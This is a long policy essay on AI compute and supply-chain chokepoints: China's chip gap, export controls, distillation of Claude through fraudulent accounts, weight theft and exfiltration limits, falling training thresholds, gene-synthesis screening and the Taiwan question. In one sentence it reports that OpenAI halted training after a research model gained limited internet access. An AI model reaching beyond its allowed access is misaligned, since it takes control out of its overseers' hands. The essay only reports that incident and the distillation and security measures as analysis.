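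Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia in China's AI chip market. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese designers together have more than half the market, but Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Chinese companies' choice of chips therefore depends partly on what they can buy, and Huawei's larger share does not mean that its chips are now as good as Nvidia's.

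### China's share of the world's compute

China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 72 percent, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites 15 percent for China and 74 percent for the United States, from data that the US Federal Reserve considers uncertain. Both figures for China probably understate the computing power Chinese companies can use, because these companies also rent chips from foreign owners.

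Satellite images provide a separate check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. From the heat these units can remove, they estimated how much power the computers inside could draw, and then how many chips that power could run. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States, has about 14 times as much. The roughly 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together have only about 60 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

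### Seven months behind

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these figures. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many tests and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2026 they are still some months behind.

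China's lag gets shorter at each step from the machines to the finished models:

| Stage | Approximate lag behind the leader |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | 17 to 19 years |
| Immersion DUV machines | 17 years |
| AI chips | 4 years |
| National computing power | 2 years |
| AI models | 7 months |

The first two rows compare Chinese machines of 2025 with the ASML models they most resemble. The figure for national computing power is a rough calculation. The United States has 7.2 times China's share. If China's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate, China would reach the present American level in ln 7.2 / ln 2.6, or about 2.1, years.

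The lag shrinks from one step to the next because Chinese companies can partly make up for earlier weaknesses. SMIC exposes a layer several times because its machines print less finely, and Huawei links more chips because each one is slower. Model developers have used foreign chips that they bought legally before a rule changed, imported illegally or rented abroad. They also make do with fewer chips by training more efficiently and by learning from published research and from the leading models themselves. A follower can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments because it already knows that a result is possible and often roughly how to get it.

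China also has enough total computing power for a few strong developers. Its ten percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is 2 million, slightly more than the 1.7 million OpenAI had then. No Chinese developer has access to all of it, but one training run needs only a small part.

A comparison of the best models misses much of what the controls achieved, because a developer with few chips can train one good model and still be unable to serve many customers, run large numbers of AI agents or try as many research ideas as its rivals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The comparison also covers only released models, so it would miss an American developer's lead in unreleased ones.

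It is hard to say how much of the seven-month lead the controls caused, since American companies might have led anyway. Even if the controls caused all of it, a Chinese developer would reach any given dangerous capability less than a year after an American one. That could be long enough to prepare a defence or negotiate, but it would not stop the developer from building the technology. The controls have done more to limit how widely China can use AI, and this may matter more if the danger comes from millions of copies working at once than if one capable model is enough.

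### What full self-sufficiency would cost

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion in initial investment, including $350 billion to $420 billion for the United States. Chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. The AI boom has since raised both demand for chips and the price of a leading factory, so the investment needed today would be higher. The association's members profit from international trade, which gave it a reason to stress the cost of self-sufficiency.

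A large country could afford such a sum. China spent $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and at that rate its spending would match the American estimate in seven to nine years. The missing experience is a harder problem, because money cannot buy it immediately. According to Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025), full self-sufficiency is unlikely any time soon, because China now has to replace the equipment and materials as well as the factories.

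Chinese chips also cost more for the same computing power. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Ascend buys less than a third as much computing power. The two chips offer about the same value for tasks that depend mainly on how fast data moves in and out of memory. A Chinese developer can therefore avoid much of the extra cost by using the Ascend for those tasks, as long as Huawei can get enough fast memory to build the chips.

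## What can be copied, or made with fewer suppliers

Suppliers who withhold inputs can stop somebody from making a product but not from copying one that already exists, so a single builder with a complete supply chain can equip many others who have none. Somebody could copy a finished AI model's weights out of a data centre in hours, and would then need only a computer that can run them. Physical technologies can take much longer to reproduce. Chinese engineers may need another decade to build what ASML sells, and Pakistan still faced years of engineering after Khan stole centrifuge plans.

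### Running a model takes far less than training it

Developers estimate the compute that a language model needs with two rules of thumb. If N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training text, then

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

running ≈ 2 × N operations per token

Training a model therefore takes about as much compute as running the finished model for three times the number of tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and three times that is about 44 trillion. Using a copy to write a million tokens, enough for several novels, takes roughly one 44-millionth of the training compute.

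The computer also needs enough memory to hold the weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Training the model took about 2.1 million hours of H100 time, or 240 years on a single H100, but one H100 is enough to run it. Larger models need a server with eight or more chips, which many companies and universities own or can rent.

Refusing to sell new chips cannot stop someone from running a few copies on chips already installed, but it can limit how many copies run at once.

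### Published, stolen and imitated models

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss-120b can keep it, pass it on and retrain it to answer requests that OpenAI taught it to refuse. Chinese developers in particular have embraced open-weight releases, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Open weights also benefit outside researchers, who can study the models, and small companies, which can use them without depending on a few large ones.

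Publication is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of publishing its model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

Thieves may also take weights that a developer keeps secret. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's best model, so the risk is hard to measure. In the closest recent case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them while setting up a company in China. He would still have needed factories, chips and time to use those documents.

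A thief with the weights would need much less. The file for gpt-oss-120b is a little over 60 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under ten minutes. Developers can slow a theft by restricting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes three months, which gives security staff time to notice.

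Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, does not require the weights. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

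In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also dismissed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the data taken from American models.

The evidence for such a strong claim is thin. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

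The agencies refer to billions of tokens. Ten billion would be less than 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Those tokens may be unusually valuable because they can include a stronger model's worked reasoning, but the company still has to train its own model on them. Distillation therefore reduces the number of chips a builder needs but does not eliminate the need for them.

It also gives the developer of the stronger model a supplier's power to refuse. Anthropic already bars customers in China. According to the agencies, Chinese companies get around such bans through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switch to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get the same poor answers without knowing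 why.

### The falling compute threshold

Even a builder who copies nothing needs fewer chips each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today / g^t

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

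capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays constant if the logarithm of compute falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means dividing compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

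At this rate, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. If H100s do useful work at 40 percent of their peak speed, finishing the run in three months would take about 32,000 H100s today and about 900 in two years. By then, a Chinese customer renting slightly fewer H100s than BIS's licensing threshold of roughly 760 could finish it in three and a half months.

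The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on only three families of models, and plausible values of g run from 1 (no progress) to 50. Scher and Thiergart used an older estimate of about 3. The last column of the table shows how g affects the time a builder with 1 percent of a leader's compute would need to match the leader's present model. That time is ln 100 / ln g years.

| Yearly reduction (g) | A 10^26 run after two years | Delay with 1% of the compute |
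|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 years |

Small builders may gain less than this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every size because they lacked the data to test this. A builder also has to learn the new methods, which leading developers often keep secret.

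On the other hand, the threshold may already be lower than most outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Other leading models seem to use far more operations. Our World in Data (2026) gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic says that outsiders have tended to overestimate its figures, and they may have overestimated OpenAI's too.

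Lawmakers have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute to decide which models to regulate, for example in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a rule based only on this number could miss capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold each year, lowering the threshold to a tenth makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

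In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) was alarmed by Kaplan's disclosure because many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large chip clusters. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors could miss a dangerous project. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods of 2026 would reduce this to 10^26, which is still a very large run.

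A falling threshold matters most if one fixed level of capability is dangerous, as with Kemp's basic centrifuges. The improvements that lower the threshold also help leading developers pull further ahead, so a developer with few chips may never catch up.

### DNA made to order

Rönn names laboratory equipment as the input that could be withheld to stop someone from making a bioweapon. Most of this equipment is a poor chokepoint, because companies in many countries make the standard machines and hospitals, universities and food producers buy them. There is also a large second-hand market. Microbes reproduce by themselves, so whoever has a culture no longer depends on its supplier.

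Orders for synthetic DNA are closer to a chokepoint. Specialised companies make DNA to a customer's specification, which saves laboratories much difficult work. Before accepting an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

The main group of companies that have promised to do this is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Its few dozen members have, by its own estimate, about 80 percent of the world's capacity. Like Groves's 97 percent of uranium output, this share is weak evidence that a determined buyer would fail, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. Buying DNA is also easier than buying uranium was, since a single small order may be enough.

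Screening can also fail at companies that do it. Researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous influenza virus with 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had filled the orders. The sales were legal, and companies might have caught a more obvious order. But the result suggests that a count of companies that screen overstates how many would refuse a dangerous order.

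Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, verify their customers, report suspicious requests and keep records. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. As of early 2026, no federal law required private companies to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

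The American framework applied only to buyers with federal funding, so it covered university laboratories but not private buyers without such funding. A law that bound every seller would cover both. Other countries would need similar laws, because DNA is cheap to ship abroad.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, could weaken even a universal rule. The 2024 framework therefore also covered their manufacturers. A few companies still supply the hardware and chemicals for these machines, so regulators could require built-in screening software. They would have to do so before many machines without it were in use.

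### Could one project replace its suppliers?

A builder with good enough AI and robots might not have to copy anything or wait for thresholds to fall, because it could make its own inputs. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted this. His *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) groups together several visions of the future in which a small part of the world needs hardly anything from the rest. One is the "genie" factory, which would turn a few standard molecules into most of what people want, including more genie factories. Another is a small group that suddenly grows large enough to take over everything.

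Hanson objects that the worldwide division of labour is what made people rich. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and he expects the traders to remain far ahead. A project that makes its own chips, tools and chemicals spreads its people over thousands of tasks that specialists elsewhere do better. He suspects that self-sufficiency appeals to us because our ancestors lived in small tribes that had good reason to fear depending on their neighbours.

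Hanson defended this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the exchange took place mainly in late 2008, and the two debated live in 2011. In his opening chapter of their book version, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that invents tools to help it invent better tools, keeps them all to itself, and plans to outgrow the world economy. He thought investors should be sceptical, because such cycles of improvement are common but usually run out, and a company generally gains more by selling its tools and buying everyone else's.

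Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to improve its own program would be different. Knowledge crosses borders, so no country keeps the full benefit of its discoveries, and rich countries stay fairly close to one another. An AI's improvements to itself could stay inside one project and make the next improvement easier. The main question is whether the important knowledge leaks out faster than a project can build on it.

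So far the record of AI developers supports Hanson's view. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the leaders were only about four months apart. They also all depended on the same few chip suppliers. But leaks such as distillation, which keep one project from getting far ahead, also help a builder that suppliers have refused to serve.

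More recent evidence is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster at OpenAI since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Davidson thinks AI could greatly accelerate AI research without any new chips, but he says no one can check this until companies publish more data.

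Software alone cannot replace a mine or a chip factory. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could eventually overcome this limit too, first by directing human workers and later by using robots for the physical work. They estimate that fully automated production could then double about once a year with today's technology. Even at that speed, a project that began with a thousandth of the world's output would need about ten years to match the rest of the world, assuming the rest did not grow. A large country would start with a much larger share, so automation would free it from foreign suppliers long before it freed a small group.

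Today's robots offer little evidence that this is near. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. For years, robots at the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc have built other robots for weeks at a time with nobody present, but Fanuc still buys materials and components from other companies. Its robots replaced workers, and replacing its suppliers would also require automating the suppliers' factories and those of the companies that supply them.

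The tacit knowledge of companies like Zeiss would be the hardest part to replace. An AI that could run experiments and learn from failed attempts might acquire it much faster than a new team of engineers would, shortening the delay that a veto causes. No AI system is known to have reproduced such a supplier from scratch.

Rönn also counts skilled workers among those who can refuse, and automation may weaken that part of his safeguard sooner. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work. If AI systems had been doing most of the work at Google, the company would have had to worry about fewer people refusing.

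## Dependence within and between rival blocs

Rönn's safeguard restrains builders who need something from people they do not control. It hardly applies to the leading American AI developers, because their chip designers, chip factories, toolmakers, memory makers and cloud companies are nearly all in the United States or in places that depend on it for protection. These companies also want to sell to them.

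### Willing suppliers

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in the Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that American AI developers hear about new chips first and get the first chance to buy them. He said Nvidia even invests in developers that do not have enough money. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) calls Nvidia a major investor in that company. If a supplier that owns part of its customer refuses to sell to it, the supplier loses the sale and its shares in the customer lose value.

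Huang also spends much of his time persuading Nvidia's suppliers to expand. These companies hold the chokepoints, and Nvidia is their best customer. Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments to chip factories, memory makers and packagers at almost $100 billion. Huang thinks any shortage of chips, packaging or EUV machines can end within two or three years if suppliers believe the demand will be there.

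Patel also said that five large cloud companies bring in 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If their shares are equal and profit is proportional to revenue, each provides 12 percent of Nvidia's profit. Refusing to sell to one of them makes financial sense only if the sale would cost Nvidia more than 0.12 / 0.88, or about 14 percent, of its profit from everyone else. A legal sale to a well-known American company is unlikely to cost it that much.

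The clearest interruptions to frontier training in 2026 were two pauses that OpenAI chose to make and could end when it wanted. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

### Could the United States continue alone?

The other members of the bloc could in principle refuse to supply American AI developers. If the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all did so, the United States would still have Nvidia and the other chip designers, most of the design software, Intel's factories and TSMC's new one in Arizona. But Intel trails TSMC, Micron makes most of its advanced memory in Asia, and the leading suppliers of wafers and light-sensitive coatings are Japanese. The EUV machines already in American factories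 also need parts and service from ASML. Production of new AI chips would probably fall to a small fraction of its present level within months.

The chips already in place would last much longer. Epoch AI attributes 72 percent of the world's AI computing power to the United States, or about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if no chip lasted longer than three years, nearly 9 million H100-equivalents would remain after a two-year halt in supply, compared with the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

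Training methods would also keep improving. If computing capacity normally grows 2.6-fold a year and methods become six times as efficient, effective computing capacity grows about 16-fold. On the logarithmic scale that Ho and colleagues use to measure capability, new chips contribute only about a third of that growth (ln 2.6 / ln 15.6 = 0.35). The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and researchers need chips to test new methods, so losing new chips could slow progress by more than a third. Still, the United States could probably continue frontier development alone for at least two or three years, and a single dangerous project could continue for longer.

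Refusing would also do the allies serious harm. ASML needs light sources from its American subsidiary Cymer, everyone needs American design software, and American companies buy much of the advanced output of TSMC and SK Hynix. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection. Washington has threatened to withdraw that protection before, including from South Korea in the dispute that led it to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

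Pham and Scholten think the bloc could break up. They write that President Trump's tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, whose governments must now decide whether to keep following American chip policy. They add that China's foreign minister courted European leaders in March 2026. But a European government that broke with Washington would more likely sell to China again than refuse to supply OpenAI. Both blocs would then have willing suppliers, instead of only one.

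### China's rare earths and gallium

China is the one important supplier outside the American-led bloc. In April 2025, during a trade war over American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

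In October 2025 China greatly expanded its controls, adding five more rare earths and, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. For the first time, the rules also covered goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, and Beijing would decide case by case on supplies for advanced chips. A Dutch company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a lithography machine to a factory in Taiwan.

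| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, related technology, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April licences had quick effects. China's exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. There is no sign of a comparable interruption among AI developers, and OpenAI's compute at least tripled that year.

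China suspended the October rules for a year before their main foreign provisions were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so it is unknown what they would have stopped. The suspension followed Trump's threat of an extra 100 percent tariff and his meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. The United States lowered some tariffs and also suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted one.

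China has since extended its side of the truce by only two months at a time. It announced the extension for rare earths on 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to expire. The extension for gallium and the other two metals followed about two weeks later, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. Short extensions let China keep threatening restrictions in the next round of talks, but they also give American buyers a continuing reason to stockpile and find other sources.

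### Two vetoes that cancel out

Each side has mostly used its leverage to make the other side sell. China resumed exports of rare earth magnets and regained access to American design software. It then suspended its October rules in exchange for relief from American export restrictions. American controls slowed China's growth in computing power, but Chinese pressure loosened those controls. Together, the two sides' leverage probably led to more AI development than the American controls alone would have allowed.

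A small model shows why this is likely. Suppose each bloc's AI project advances at speed 1 if the other bloc supplies it and at the lower speed 1 − d if the other refuses. Each bloc likes its own progress, dislikes its rival's with weight w, and worries about the danger from both projects with weight r. Its payoff is

own speed − w × rival's speed − r × (own speed + rival's speed)

If both blocs supply each other, each gets 1 − w − 2r. If both refuse, each gets (1 − d) × (1 − w − 2r). Both are better off refusing only if

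w + 2r > 1

If w = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the left side is 0.6. Either bloc gains by being the only one to refuse supplies, because it slows its rival without slowing itself. Once the other retaliates, both are worse off, so they agree to resume supplying each other. This cooperation returns both AI projects to full speed. If the blocs feared the technology more, with r = 0.4, the left side would be 1.2 and both would prefer to keep slowing each other.

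The model leaves out lost sales, which make refusing even less attractive. It also treats each bloc as a single decision-maker concerned mainly with AI, while the real negotiators also cared about tariffs and soybeans. But unlike Rönn's argument, it distinguishes each bloc's ability to slow the other, which comes from dependence, from the reason for both to stay slow, which comes only from fear of the technology.

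### Is a joint AI project any closer?

Rönn thought a more intense trade war might come first, followed by negotiations that could lead to a joint consortium to build AGI (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Both the trade war and the negotiations have happened.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September. The two governments set up bodies to manage trade and investment, agreed on a framework for $30 billion in tariff cuts, and promised better communication about AI risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

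At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

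This is more than the two countries had agreed on before, but none of the reported terms would pool chips or researchers, or limit what either side may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

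It is also unclear how much of the AI diplomacy came from dependence. Trade gave the leaders a reason to keep meeting, and AI then got onto the agenda. But the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, and they still limited their nuclear arsenals and both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because they feared nuclear war and the spread of the bomb. If the United States and China come to fear advanced AI in the same way, they could reach an agreement without needing each other's minerals or chips.

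If both blocs built AI together in a consortium, their joint project would control the whole supply chain, from minerals to data centres. No outside supplier could then stop the project to protect the rest of the world, and each bloc would have to rely on its vote inside the consortium instead.

### Why seizing Taiwan's factories would not pay

A state that cannot buy an input might try to conquer the place that makes it. TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Many commentators say a "silicon shield" keeps Taiwan safe, because both China and the United States would lose too much if a war stopped TSMC's production.

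Pham and Scholten think this explanation gives TSMC alone too much credit. If TSMC could make advanced chips with only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China would have a good reason to invade, because it could take over the factories and catch up at once. But a conqueror would also need ASML's machines, German mirrors and lasers, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Those suppliers are thousands of kilometres away and would presumably stop deliveries. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

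The two political scientists compare the chain to a *testudo*, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They contrast it with oil and farmland, which a conqueror can use. Japan seized the oil fields in what is now Indonesia in the Second World War. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large trade with Europe, then redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. The kind of goods a state trades therefore matters more for peace than the volume of its trade.

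Their argument builds on a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compares international crises that escalated with those that did not. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that checks each case for certain features and identifies which combinations accompany an outcome. The study concludes that complex value chains are, on the whole, pacifying. It looks at parts and materials, whereas most earlier research on trade and conflict used figures for finished goods, according to IGCC, a research institute of the University of California. But the method cannot easily rule out other causes for the patterns it finds. Few past crises involved anything like an EUV machine, and the semiconductor part of the study covers a single case, in which the feared war has not happened.

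The argument also applies to only one motive for invasion. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a government that wants the island for reasons of nationhood may accept that an invasion would leave the factories useless. It might even see their loss as an advantage. American controls already bar Chinese companies from ordering the best AI chips from TSMC, while American developers depend on TSMC for nearly all of theirs. A war that destroyed the factories would cut off many of China's ordinary chips, but it would also end the supply that gives the United States its lead in AI.

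Pham and Scholten acknowledge that China could blockade Taiwan or pressure it in other ways instead of invading. They think the supply chain discourages these steps too, though less strongly than it discourages a full invasion.

### Why a state might fight sooner

In the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, trade preserves peace only while leaders expect to keep their access to markets and resources. A state that depends heavily on trade and expects to lose it may start a war.

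A simple version of this reasoning compares waiting with fighting. Let B be what a state gains from trade, C what it would lose if others cut it off, and p the chance that trade continues. Then

value of waiting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose continued trade would bring a state a benefit (B) of 10, and being cut off would do it harm (C) of 20. If the state is 90 percent sure that trade will continue, waiting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If it is only 50 percent sure, waiting is worth 5 − 10 = −5. If a war would secure the same goods by conquest but do harm of 12, its net value is 10 − 12 = −2. The state would therefore keep the peace in the first case and fight in the second. Japan imported about 80 percent of its oil from the United States when Washington cut off supplies in 1941. It went to war within months and took the oil fields it needed.

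Chips change the calculation because conquest does not secure them. If war lowers the state's payoff by 12 and also cuts off its supplies, fighting is worth −20 − 12 = −32. Waiting is worth −20 at worst, when the state is certain to lose its supplies. Copeland's reason for war therefore largely disappears if Pham and Scholten are right that nobody can capture the supply chain.

The calculation also shows how export controls weaken the chain's deterrent effect. With trade 90 percent safe, fighting is worse than waiting by 7 + 32 = 39. Once the state has lost its supplies, the difference is only 12, the loss from the war itself. Pham and Scholten's main complaint about American policy is that the controls each make sense alone but together push China to replace foreign suppliers, which leaves it with less to lose in a war over Taiwan.

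They make a similar point about the United States, which has committed more than $50 billion to chip factories at home. If the country no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it might be less willing to defend them. They would accept a TSMC plant in Arizona, because it still depends on Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers, but they oppose trying to move the whole supply chain to the United States. They recommend narrow export controls on technologies with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

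Even if conquest is useless, a government that feared its rival would gain a permanent military advantage from AI might attack to prevent it. Export controls meant to preserve such an advantage could make that fear worse. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the fear is in Beijing.

### The case for selling and the case for denying

Huang made the best-known case for selling chips to China. He told Patel that the United States should always be first and have the most computing power, but that refusing to sell does little to secure this. China has abundant electricity, makes its own chips and can link more of them together to make up for their lower speed. He thinks China already has enough computing power to create the dangers people worry about, so refusing to sell gives up the second-largest computing market for little gain in safety.

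He cares most about software developers, and he says about half of them are in China. If they write for Nvidia's chips, their models run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If they write for Huawei's, American suppliers could lose other markets too. Some American officials have made similar arguments. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

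Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposite case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which calls chips and the tools to make them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He believes China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. He mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for total surveillance at home and military domination abroad. He thinks refusing to sell China these chips and tools is perhaps the most important single step against this. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he likened the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", but Huang called such comparisons lunacy.

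Both men had money at stake. Nvidia wanted the Chinese market back, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That does not settle whether his argument was right. American officials also remain divided. Earlier in November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

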